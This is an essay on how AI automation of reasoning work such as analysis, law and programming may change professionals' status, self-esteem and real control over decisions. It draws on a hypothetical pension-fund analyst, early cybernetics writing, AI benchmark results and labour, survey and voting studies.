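# Automating reasoning work: human status, self-esteem and leadership in societies shared with AI

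## Reasoning work, status and societies shared with AI

Reasoning work is paid work whose main product is a judgement, an analysis, a design, a proof, a text or a program. Lawyers, engineers, accountants, scientists, programmers and most managers do it. For several generations it has been one of the surer ways to earn a good income, and it has also given people a reputation, a sense of being good at something difficult, and a claim to direct others. AI systems now do much of this work. A mixed society is one in which humans and AI systems both do reasoning work and both influence decisions. Economists mostly study what happens to jobs and wages in such a society. People's status, self-esteem and influence over decisions can change too, and they may not rise or fall with wages.

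### An analyst who signs

A hypothetical analyst at a pension fund has spent twelve years writing investment memos. For each one she read a company's accounts, built a spreadsheet to value it, wrote ten pages ending in a recommendation, and defended it before the fund's investment committee. In late 2026 an AI system reads the accounts, builds the spreadsheet and writes the pages. Such products exist. OpenAI designed its GPT-6.2 Astra model for projects like building a valuation workbook or drafting an investment memo, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The analyst now reads the draft, improves some wording, occasionally corrects a number, and signs.

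So far she has lost no income. She might lose some later, since a fund that gets drafts cheaply can employ fewer analysts or pay them less. She might also earn more, if she now finishes forty memos a year instead of twelve and the fund pays her a bonus for it.

She can lose status while keeping her full salary. Committee members used to ask her their questions. Now a member who doubts a figure asks the same AI system during the meeting and reads out the answer, while she waits for the next item.

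Her opinion of herself may also differ from the committee's opinion of her. The committee may admire the new memos, which are longer and contain fewer slips, while she feels worse with every compliment because she knows how little of the work was hers. Or the committee may lose interest in her while she remains content, because the part of the job she prized was always talking to the people who run the companies.

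She still has formal authority, because the fund's rules have not changed and no memo goes to the committee without her signature. But suppose she signed all forty drafts last year and never reversed a recommendation. She may have correctly judged every draft to be sound, or she may have been unable to tell. Her signature looks the same in either case, so she may have kept her formal authority while losing real control over the decision.

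Before AI, these four things usually moved together because the person who did the analysis was also the person who understood it, so the fund had to pay her, listen to her and rely on her judgement. Once a machine does the analysis, that no longer holds, and a remedy for one loss may do nothing for another. A basic income would replace her salary but wouldn't bring back the committee's attention. A rule that a human must sign every memo would protect her post but might protect nothing else.

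### The terms

Whether a job counts as reasoning work depends on its main product. Structural engineering counts because it produces calculations and drawings, while pouring concrete does not because it produces a floor. Many jobs combine reasoning with physical work. Surgeons reason all day, but surgery is excluded because its main product is an operation. Radiology is included because radiologists produce written reports.

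Status is the respect and deference that a person or group receives from others. It is distinct from income and formal power, so a badly paid poet can have much more of it than a rich landlord. A senior doctor has status when the juniors on the ward stop talking as she comes in and act on her suggestions without waiting for orders.

Self-esteem is a person's own judgement of their worth. Professional identity is the part of a person's self-understanding that rests on belonging to an occupation and being good at it. A translator has a strong professional identity if she introduces herself as a translator and mentally corrects her colleagues' translations as she reads them. If she stops getting commissions, she may lose much of that identity and still think well of herself, perhaps because she is prouder of the children she has raised. Someone with little else to be proud of could also lose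 self-esteem.

Occupational prestige is the standing the public gives to an occupation, and researchers usually measure it by asking survey respondents to rate job titles. It attaches to the title, not the person. A careless doctor whose colleagues avoid her has low status on her ward, but she still benefits from the prestige of medicine when she tells a stranger what she does.

Recent sociology contains ideas similar to that of a mixed society. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) assume that humans and machines form a single social system, whose outcomes nobody can work out from human or machine behaviour alone. Some of the effects they describe are indirect. For example, people can act differently merely because they suspect a machine is present. Their review covers machines that act autonomously among people, such as trading algorithms and Wikipedia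 bots, but excludes systems that work in the background, such as recommendation algorithms. "Mixed society" is a broader term that also covers the analyst's drafting system, which shapes the committee's decisions but never appears before it under its own name.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) suggests that machine outputs can gain authority through delegation and organisational rules, even when the system has no humanlike understanding of its role. The paper offers this as a possibility for researchers to test. At the pension fund, it could happen through one line in a manual. If analysts must justify in writing any departure from the system's valuation, but need not justify accepting it, that valuation becomes the default without anyone having explicitly decided to defer to it.

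### Two forecasts from the early computer age

Worry about machines doing mental work is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Cybernetics* (1948), which named the study of control and communication in machines and living beings, the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared the coming change with the arrival of steam power. He described the first industrial revolution as "the devaluation of the human arm by the competition of machinery", in a passage that Radical Notes reprints as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. No wage on which an American labourer with a pick could live, he wrote, was low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He argued that the modern revolution was bound to devalue the human brain in the same way.

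Devaluation in this argument means a fall in price. Wiener (1950) made the point more harshly in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He regarded the automatic machine as the economic equivalent of a slave, and wrote that labour that competes with slave labour must accept the economic conditions of slave labour. The forecast therefore bears most directly on the analyst's income. But Wiener also objected to assessing the new machines by the money they save, and wanted a society based on values other than buying and selling. By the second edition of *Cybernetics*, he thought the social dangers had "risen well above the horizon".

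Later retellings of Wiener's original warning tend to omit its limit. He expected machines to devalue the brain at least in its simpler and more routine decisions, but thought that skilled scientists and administrators might survive, much as skilled carpenters had survived the factory. That limit has held up less well than the rest of the forecast, because the systems of 2026 do a good deal of what scientists and administrators do.

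The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took a hopeful view in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), proposing a close partnership in which humans would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the "routinizable work" in between. He based this partly on a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957, which showed that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. In one case he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the data comparable, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds.

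Licklider observed only himself, which he admitted was thin evidence, but his example matters more for what it assumes. He could judge quickly and reliably because he knew the field and because the finished graph made the answer plain. Without both conditions, the human's part gets much harder. The pension fund's analyst has almost exactly Licklider's division of labour, and whether it still works for her depends on whether a forty-page draft is as easy to judge as a graph.

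Licklider claimed only that humans and machines would work together for a "fairly long interim", a limit that people who invoke the partnership today often forget. Humans would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions then thought exclusively human, and he was content to concede the distant future to them. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would need until 1980 to do much military thinking alone, which left perhaps fifteen years to use the partnership; Licklider added that the fifteen might be 10 or 500. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, holds a similar view today. In *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, he told Jones (2025) that humans and AI together would outperform either alone, but that,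 as in chess, using AI alone would eventually be more efficient.

Licklider also described an arrangement less flattering to people, which already existed in large military control systems. Engineers had tried to automate everything, fallen short, and left human operators to do the rest. The operators were there "more to help than to be helped", and Licklider refused to call this symbiosis. An organisation chart may not show the difference between this arrangement and symbiosis, since in both a human has duties alongside a machine.

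### What AI can do in December 2026

The strongest AI systems of December 2026 are agents that take a goal, plan the steps, use ordinary software and work for hours. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its model Claude Fable 5.2, before its release, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The most useful yardstick for everyday paid work is the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 freelance projects that human professionals had already completed. Its main figure, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%, or six projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude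 Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 projects. The table adds results from between those dates, taken from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Published | AI system | Automation rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
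| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The projects come from 23 categories of work, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. In Mazeika and colleagues' method, three human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. This test is stricter than a set of exam questions, because a project with a good drawing still fails if a file is missing.

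Better models account for only part of the rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent to criticise the work before submission. It also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, not far below the median project's human labour cost.

The index excludes projects that require dealing with a client or working in a team, so a score of 100% would not cover the analyst's half-hour in front of the committee. But it probably understates AI's progress on work like hers, because it was designed to include less software, research and writing than earlier tests, and AI was already relatively strong in those areas.

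Tests inside a real workplace give a more mixed picture. The research group Epoch AI tried AI systems on its own staff's usual tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top systems scored 65% on average. After a later round that included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch sets for employees. An AI system that does two-thirds of a job well is still enough to change who drafts the work and who checks it, and the analyst is in that position now.

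### From automated work to human control

Her case raises questions that build on one another. The first is whose work AI takes over. People who lose analysis, writing and programming to AI have often based their claim to lead on being good at that work, which was seldom true of people who lost manual work to machines. The next questions are how being outperformed affects a person's self-esteem and how a profession responds when outsiders can get its main product cheaply. These reactions affect who directs whom, because people who no longer trust their own judgement, or whose colleagues no longer ask for it, are in a weak position to overrule a system whose answers seem better informed.

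Most organisations answer worries about AI with some form of Licklider's division, in which the machine proposes and a human decides. Whether the human's approval then controls anything is partly an empirical question, and the early evidence is not encouraging. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that humans and AI working together can do worse than either would alone, mostly because the humans often let a wrong suggestion stand.

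## How automating reasoning differs from automating manual labour

In the nineteenth century, factory machinery took over the trade of artisan shoemakers. Like them, the pension fund's analyst spent years acquiring a skill that a machine now supplies cheaply. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) describes historical research showing that the shoemakers never made up their lost earnings, because they could not get into comparable careers. Their children lost too, because they could no longer follow their fathers into the trade.

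Machines were therefore taking away people's crafts and prospects long before AI. Anyone who thinks AI is socially different has to say what is new. The table gives five likely candidates in their simplest form.

| | Automating manual labour | Automating reasoning work |
|---|---|---|
| Who is affected | Mostly people without degrees, on low or middling pay | Mostly graduates, on higher pay |
| What the work meant to them | A wage | A calling and a source of standing |
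| Whether a higher-status job is open | Yes, in offices and the professions | No, because AI can do those jobs too |
| How fast a skill can be copied | As fast as firms can install machines | As fast as firms can add computing power |
| Political voice | Weak | Strong |

Parts of this table are wrong. Many manual workers valued much about their work besides the wage, and the rows on better jobs and political voice need qualifying. The rows on who is affected and on copying are the most accurate.

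### The people affected

An occupation's AI exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, which is different from the number of jobs lost. To measure exposure to new technology over time, Huben Liu and three other economists compared patents from 1850 to 2024 with descriptions of the tasks in American jobs, and treated a task as exposed when a patent's wording closely matched it. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) reports that manual tasks were the most exposed throughout. Mental tasks became steadily more exposed from about the middle of the twentieth century, as computers spread, but over the century as a whole new technology favoured jobs that paid more and required more education.

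For the next five to ten years, the economists' model instead projects that AI will lower demand for white-collar jobs relative to manual ones, with the largest fall in jobs that need an average amount of education. This is a forecast about shares, so manual jobs could make up a larger share of a smaller total number of jobs. The economists also found that exposure to AI usually slowed an occupation's employment growth. But when only a few of an occupation's tasks were exposed, employment grew faster, because workers could put their effort into the rest of the job.

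The American workers newly exposed to automation tend to be well educated and well paid. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash*, reports Morgan Stanley research in which nearly 70% of workers in highly exposed jobs had a bachelor's degree, against about 10% in jobs with low exposure. Median pay was $97,000 in the highly exposed jobs and $46,000 in the others. A ranking of occupations by exposure in Inglese (2025), *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, has education managers and psychologists at the top, and lawyers, university teachers and legislators in the top twenty. Fitness instructors, house builders and gardeners are at the bottom.

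Many people who do reasoning work have savings that a displaced factory worker lacked, and these can replace lost pay but not lost status. According to Morgan Stanley, the top fifth of American earners own shares worth about six times their yearly earnings from work, while the bottom two-fifths own shares worth about one year's earnings.

### How a skill is copied

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use the distinction between codifiable and tacit knowledge to separate AI from earlier kinds of automation. Codifiable knowledge can be written down as explicit rules and procedures. For example, a clerk can work out an employee's tax by following a manual. Tacit knowledge comes from repeated experience of what works and what fails, and the people who have it cannot fully explain it. An experienced negotiator may sense that the other side is about to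 give way but be unable to say how she knows.

| | Codifiable knowledge | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Robots | Physical AI |
| Mental work | Enterprise software | AI |

Enterprise software means the programs companies use to manage their payrolls, accounts and stock. Physical AI means AI-controlled robots, which may in future do manual work that depends on tacit knowledge, such as caregiving or construction.

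Before AI, automating a task required somebody to state the rule. A programmer could interview a payroll clerk and turn her answers into code, but an interview with a negotiator would have produced little that a computer could use. AI systems learn from examples instead. A developer trains a model on many cases, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it does well on similar cases. Nobody has to put the skill into words. Ide and Talamàs describe the result as knowledge that is codifiable for machines but not for humans, since a company can copy the parameters exactly but no person could learn the skill by reading them.

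Once a model has a skill, the only limit on its use is computing power. A firm can run a thousand copies of the model at once, whereas a human expert can apply her knowledge only during working hours, and training a second expert takes years. Automation of manual labour spreads more slowly than automation of reasoning, even when the knowledge is fully codified, because a factory has to buy, ship and install each additional robot.

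Automating reasoning affects status as well as productivity. Ide and Talamàs call people with tacit knowledge bottlenecks, because an organisation can do only as much of their kind of work as they have time for. Being a bottleneck is often pleasant, since colleagues wait for the expert's view, arrange meetings around her and forgive her bad moods. A new AI model that can value companies ends this treatment for valuation experts at every fund that subscribes to it, and can do so within weeks. Shoemakers, by contrast, could hope that machines would take years to reach their town.

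The division between codifiable and tacit knowledge doesn't match the one between manual and reasoning work. Enterprise software was automating clerks' codifiable mental work decades before language models existed. Factories replaced shoemakers without reproducing their knowledge, by breaking shoemaking into simple steps that machines and less skilled workers could carry out. AI makes it possible to automate a whole skill without first breaking it into such steps.

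Firms can also be slow to use an AI skill, even though it can be copied quickly. A hospital, for example, may take years to change who does what. Lichtenberg describes a survey of nearly 14,000 workers in which economists found that only 16.8% of medical secretaries used AI, although exposure scores predicted 61%. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors made the secretaries cautious.

### Exposure and the meaning of jobs

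Two 2026 studies tested whether AI affects better jobs than earlier automation did. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of exposure estimates for the same 417 occupations. One set, from 2013, gives the probability that computers could take over each occupation. The other, from 2023, gives the share of each occupation's tasks that a language model with suitable software could help someone do in half the time or less.

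The measure of job quality came from a survey of 2.7 million people by Payscale, a company that collects pay data. For each occupation, it averaged the percentage of workers who were satisfied with their job and the percentage who thought their job made the world a better place. A straight line was then fitted to each set of estimates.

With the 2013 estimates, the slope was -0.166, so the predicted score falls from about 70% for an occupation with no chance of automation to about 53% for one certain to be automated. Differences in automation risk account for 27% of the variation in scores. With the language-model estimates, the slope was 0.046, so the most exposed occupations scored slightly higher than the least exposed, but exposure accounts for only 1% of the variation. The earlier pattern, in which automation threatened mainly the less satisfying jobs, has disappeared, though the new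 relationship is too weak to show that AI mainly affects meaningful work.

Payscale ran its survey between 2013 and 2015, so both comparisons use the same opinions, and only the estimates of what machines can do have changed. The question about making the world a better place is also a narrow test of meaning, since a jeweller might answer no and still love the work. Many of the jobs rated automatable in 2013 were clerical rather than manual.

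In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) examined working conditions in 754 US occupations, using 21 ratings from O\*NET, the US government's occupation database. Yu grouped the ratings into scores for danger (hazards and protective equipment), dirt (outdoor work and unpleasant surroundings) and dullness (repetition, a pace set by machines and a lack of discretion over one's own work). Yu then compared occupations within the same broad family, such as healthcare or construction.

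Occupations with higher AI exposure had better conditions on all three scores. When exposure to language models was one standard deviation higher, the combined score for bad conditions was 0.35 standard deviations lower. Much of this is because AI is better suited to desk work. After Yu adjusted for physical demands, required preparation and wages, the figure shrank to about 0.10, which is too small to distinguish reliably from zero. A link of 0.19 remained with a second exposure measure, based on the abilities each job requires.

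Yu's most useful result for understanding status comes from splitting the dullness score into repetition and lack of discretion. Exposure to language models had a clear negative link with lack of discretion (-0.33) but a weak and uncertain one with repetition (-0.10). Yu did not test whether this difference could be due to chance. Still, people in exposed occupations seem to have more say over which tasks they do and in what order, and they could lose some of it if their job becomes approving a system's drafts. The ratings are averages for whole occupations and don't measure what workers want, which varies, since some people enjoy outdoor work and some would gladly give up decisions that others value.

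### Manual workers valued more than the wage

Neither study asked individual workers what they valued. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) put this question to 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, an AI company where Jacobs also works, supported the survey. Workers rated the importance of pay, benefits, purpose, learning, contributing to society, belonging, meeting people and recognition from others. Jacobs then sorted them into four profiles by the kind of reward they rated highest.

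Jacobs also asked each worker in the survey whether they would voluntarily leave their job for a guaranteed income of 60% of their current salary, with benefits such as healthcare and pension preserved. If they refused, Jacobs raised the offer in steps of 10 percentage points, up to 120%.

| Profile | What the worker rates highest | Share of workers with a profile | Median offer accepted, as % of salary | Refused even 120% |
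|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning, contribution | 33% | 80% | 23% |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% | 70% | 14% |
| Community | Belonging, meeting people | 23% | 70% | 17% |
| Status-driven | Recognition from others | 17% | 60% | 17% |

The medians in the table leave out people who refused every offer. Including them raises each median by 10 points and keeps the order the same.

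Transactional workers are not concentrated in manual jobs, which undermines the simple contrast between manual and reasoning work. The intrinsic profile fit 38% of professionals and 34% of managers, but also 33% of craft workers and 31% of service and sales workers. Household income made almost no difference. Among white-collar workers, 21% refused even 120% of their salary, compared with 17% of blue-collar workers. Jacobs also cites older research on the pride that skilled tradespeople and industrial craft workers take in tangible skills and self-reliance, so a displaced machinist, like a displaced lawyer, could lose an identity.

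The profiles show what a person values most but not how much they value it. A roofer and an architect can both put purpose first, yet one may have more to lose. The answers about guaranteed income give some sign of this. Intrinsic workers demanded more income than transactional ones, and the gap was largest among professionals, technicians and managers. Among manual workers it was small and statistically uncertain. Steeper career ladders and greater autonomy in white-collar jobs may explain part of the difference. As Jacobs points out, workers may also adapt their values to their circumstances, so that someone in a routine job learns to care mainly about the pay.

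### Why status-driven workers asked for the least

It may seem odd that people who care most about recognition would leave for the least money. Jacobs's model of the decision helps to explain it. In simplified notation, a worker is indifferent between staying and leaving when

T = M + (W − O) / a

where T is the guaranteed income, M is the current salary, W is the value of the job's other rewards, O is the value of similar rewards that the worker expects outside the job, and a is the value of an extra unit of money.

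Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and all rewards are measured in dollars, so that a equals 1. She values the purpose and company her job provides at $12,000 a year and expects to find only $4,000 worth elsewhere, so she would need $58,000 to leave, or 116% of her salary. A colleague with the same job and salary also values these rewards at $12,000 but is confident of finding $20,000 worth elsewhere, so he would leave for $42,000, or 84% of his salary.

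Status-driven workers seem to reason like the colleague. When asked what they would do if they lost their job but had a guaranteed income, 55% said they would look for other paid work or start a business, and they were the most confident of finding an equally good job. The income would support them while they tried to move up. This explanation is incomplete, because after Jacobs adjusted for age, occupation and other characteristics, community and intrinsic workers were almost as likely as status-driven ones to plan on more paid work (47% against 49%). Jacobs suggests that status-driven workers are also less attached to their current job.

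The formula leaves out free time. It predicts that purely transactional workers would demand their full salary, but half of those who accepted an offer took 70% or less. The offers started at 60%, so some people might have accepted less. The answers are also hypothetical and come from a survey at a single point in time.

Leaving a job voluntarily with an income is also quite different from being displaced by a machine. A status-driven manager who takes the income and starts a consultancy can tell her friends it is a promotion. If AI does her old job better than she did, and would do the consultancy's work better too, the value of O falls and the income she would need rises. The survey therefore measures how easily people think they can replace their status while good alternatives exist, not whether AI will leave them any.

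### Whether a better job is open

For most of the twentieth century, there were better jobs than the ones machines were replacing. Technology raised the demand for educated workers, so a factory worker, or more often a factory worker's daughter, could in principle move into an office. This differed from the analyst's position, but fewer people made the move than the contrast suggests.

Petrova and colleagues measured these opportunities by career value, the lifetime earnings someone can expect in a given occupation and place, allowing for the chance of moving to a better-paid occupation. They traced career moves in more than 18 million American CVs from 2000 to 2017. Between 2000 and 2016, higher wages added about $16,100 to career values, but worse prospects of moving up took away about $12,500. Production workers often moved into management or engineering in 2004, but did so noticeably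 less often by 2016.

Industrial robots caused part of this decline. Petrova and colleagues compared American areas with different exposure to robots, and used robot adoption in Europe to separate the effect of robots from that of local economic trouble. One additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered local career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Lower wages accounted for about two-thirds of the loss. About a third, roughly $1,100 per worker, came from blocked moves to better-paid occupations, so robots damaged the prospects of many people whose own jobs they did not directly affect. The loss was similar for people with and without a college education, and was largest for those with 6 to 20 years of experience.

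For reasoning workers, more senior jobs are also exposed to AI. A credit officer promoted to branch manager moves between two of the most exposed occupations on Inglese's list. The safest occupations on that list, such as roofing and plastering, mostly have less prestige than banking, and a fifty-year-old banker would do them poorly. Work that depends on dealing with people is a more promising alternative, since Liu and his colleagues found that interpersonal tasks were the least exposed throughout the period they studied. How far up the hierarchy AI displaces workers will depend on how capable it is, a point Ide and Talamàs develop in a model of firms.

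Early data suggest that workers who leave shrinking occupations usually don't move to better ones. Song, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, followed American workers in occupations that were both shrinking and highly exposed to AI. Those who changed occupation were 5.2 times as likely to enter another declining occupation as a growing one, and nearly 70% moved sideways or down. These figures don't cover most professionals exposed to AI, whose occupations are not shrinking, and an occupation can shrink for reasons other than AI.

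Displaced manual workers could see better jobs that machines were not taking. Displaced reasoning workers may see fewer, because they start in better jobs and much of the work above them is also reasoning work. This difference is limited, though, because many manual workers could not get the better jobs they saw.

### Exposure has not yet meant displacement

So far, few people seem to have lost their jobs because of AI. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. The average worker put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20%. People who used AI at work put it at 25%, and their estimates were 3.2 percentage points higher with an extra ten hours of use a week.

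Fear also varied with what people used AI for. About 48.5% of users with below-average fear used it for writing, compared with 33.9% of the more fearful, who were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who watch AI carry out a central part of their occupation conclude that it could replace them.

To find out whether the fear was justified, they compared occupations with different exposure before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Where exposure implied that 10 percentage points more workers would use AI, job postings fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the monthly rate of moving from work into unemployment rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a relative fall in postings of more than about 8%.

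One alternative calculation, using an Anthropic measure of exposure based largely on how people use AI, did show a significant 11% fall in postings. Hartley and colleagues distrust this result because firms already under pressure to cut costs may be quicker to adopt AI, which would make AI look responsible for cuts that would have happened anyway. Their objection is reasonable, but the finding of no effect still depends partly on how one measures exposure. They also note that other studies have found losses among young and entry-level workers.

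The study's job postings run to February 2025 and its employment records to November 2025, before almost all of AI's rise on the Remote Labor Index. The study is good evidence that AI had not caused mass layoffs by the end of 2025, but weak evidence about 2027.

AI may affect pay before it affects employment. Lichtenberg reports that research by the investment firm Apollo Global Management found real wages grew 6.7 percentage points more slowly after 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI than in those with low exposure. Employment did not change significantly. Only 11 of the 321 occupations counted as highly exposed, so a few unusual ones could strongly influence the result. The slowdown was greatest for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, at 10.7 points. There was no significant effect on the highest-paid quarter, which includes the professionals at the centre of the debate about status.

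Loss of status does not have to wait for either, as the analyst's case shows, and neither postings nor unemployment records would reveal it.

### How people react politically

According to the research that Jacobs reviews, many routine workers who lost ground to machines have moved towards right-wing populist parties, and existing benefits have done little to prevent it. This has puzzled political scientists, because these parties often do not favour larger welfare payments, and one would expect people whose incomes fall to support left-wing parties that promise redistribution. Gidron and Hall (2017) and Kurer (2020) suggest status as an explanation. A worker can receive enough money to live on and still feel that society has demoted people like him. A party's promise to restore the old order addresses that grievance in a way that larger benefits do not.

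Petrova and colleagues found a related pattern in the 2016 US presidential election. A fall of one standard deviation in local career values was associated with about 0.67 percentage points more support for Donald Trump, after controlling for the 2012 Republican vote. They are cautious about whether one caused the other. Career value measures expected earnings, so money could explain the result about as well as social standing.

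In *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, Knotz raised the possibility that AI will produce the same reaction among professionals, since highly educated people increasingly feel that technology could make them redundant. In Jacobs's survey, 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

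But Jacobs found no significant link between expecting to lose one's own job and preferring a right-wing or populist party in any of the four profiles, including the status-driven one. People who expected AI to take their job were less pessimistic than others about AI's effect on politics, and many apparently saw AI as good for their line of work. Of the status-driven workers who expected replacement, 54% thought AI would increase the number of jobs in their industry, compared with 23% of transactional workers.

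People who expected AI to damage their whole industry, however, were much gloomier about its political effects. This difference was larger among workers who valued their job for purpose, community or status than among those who valued it for pay. In Britain, people who expected such damage also believed more strongly that the political and economic system is rigged, most of all among status-driven and intrinsically motivated workers. These results fit the theory that losing standing produces resentment, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. People with a gloomy temperament may answer every question about AI gloomily, and Jacobs could not tell which belief came first.

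Inglese used surveys of British voters from 2017 to 2024 to follow people who had been in education before ChatGPT's release, and estimated how exposed to AI the jobs typical of their field of study were. Greater exposure went with slightly more left-wing views and slightly more support for redistribution. The largest estimate for redistribution was 0.026 points on a five-point scale. Effects on voting were weaker. The Labour Party gained slightly on one of three exposure measures, and Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, gained on none.

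There are several possible reasons why professionals have not turned to populist parties as some manual workers did. Few professionals have lost their jobs yet. Graduates' odds of supporting a populist party were also already about 40% lower, in Jacobs's figures. And voters who oppose AI have little reason to choose a party on that issue if the party does not oppose it too.

### Who speaks for the people affected

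Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied what parties say about AI and work, using about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to identify speeches on the subject and checked a sample of its classifications against human readers' judgements. They found 5,317 such speeches, or about one in 285. The subject was becoming more common, but it still took up less than 1% of parliamentary speech in 2026.

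Radical-right parties talked about AI much as conservatives and liberals did, as an opportunity that government should promote, and did not present it as a threat to workers. The radical left was the only party family in which a large majority of speeches described AI as a threat and the most common response was to regulate or restrict it. Across all parties, 55.2% of the proposed responses concerned investment and adoption, 21.8% regulation and restriction, and 20.6% training. Only 2.3% concerned compensation for people who lose out, even though Chueri and Törnberg counted unemployment benefits, shorter working hours and basic income as compensation.

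Reasoning workers should in principle have more political influence than factory workers had. They are richer and better educated, and some are members of parliament, an occupation among the twenty most exposed on Inglese's list. Factory workers, however, had trade unions, which gave them more influence than their incomes alone would have. The speeches suggest that reasoning workers have not yet used their influence to defend their position, or that they see no need to. Speeches are an imperfect measure, since professional associations can also lobby ministers in private, and the data end before the second half of 2026.

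Expecting to lose out may itself make people less likely to speak up. The University of Vienna reports that Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs analysed a survey of more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held that view were less satisfied with democracy and less politically active.

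The three researchers then ran experiments in the United Kingdom and the United States to test whether the belief was a cause. Some participants read about a future in which AI replaces human labour, and others about one in which it creates new jobs. Those who read about replacement expressed less trust in democratic institutions and said they were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI. Participants were reacting to a described future, not an actual loss, and the researchers do not know why they reacted as they did. They may have been worried about money, their standing, or having no say in the changes.

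## What being outperformed by a machine does to self-esteem

How badly a person takes being outperformed depends on who outperformed them and at what. Psychologists worked out much of this for human rivals long before AI could do written work. Their theories lead to two opposite predictions about AI, and experiments partly support each one.

### When a better performer hurts

In *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954), the psychologist Leon Festinger argued that people have a drive to find out how good they are. A high jumper can tell from the height he clears, but most abilities have no such measure, so people compare themselves with others. Festinger thought they mainly choose others of about their own level, and that the urge to compare weakens as the gap in ability widens. In his example, a beginner at chess does not compare himself with the masters.

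Another psychologist, Abraham Tesser, explained why someone else's success sometimes pleases people and sometimes hurts. In his self-evaluation maintenance model, which he presented most fully in 1988, the effect depends on how close the other person is, how much better they perform, and how relevant the activity is to one's self-image. A novelist whose sister wins a swimming medal can enjoy the reflected glory, but if the sister wins a literary prize, the novelist may feel worse about her own books. Closeness strengthens both reactions, so a stranger's success has little effect either way.

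A toy version with invented numbers makes the logic easier to follow. Let c be closeness and r relevance, each between 0 and 1, and let g be the other's lead. The pleasure of reflected glory is c × g × (1 − r) and the pain of comparison is c × g × r, so the net effect on self-esteem is

E = c × g × (1 − 2r)

| Who outperforms the novelist | c | g | r | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her sister, at swimming | 0.8 | 10 | 0.1 | +6.4 |
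| Her sister, at writing | 0.8 | 10 | 0.9 | −6.4 |
| A stranger, at writing | 0.1 | 10 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

People can reduce the pain of being outperformed by withdrawing from the other person, deciding that the activity never mattered much to them, or narrowing the gap, either by practising or by getting in the other person's way. In an experiment that Tesser and Jonathan Smith published in 1980, participants who believed a word-guessing game measured important abilities gave harder clues to their friends than to strangers.

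### Two predictions for AI

On one reading, AI should hardly hurt self-esteem. It didn't train alongside the pension fund's analyst and isn't part of her social circle at work, so closeness (c) is near zero. Festinger's point about gaps suggests further protection. Just as a weightlifter doesn't compare himself with a forklift, people tend not to compare themselves with others whose abilities are far from their own.

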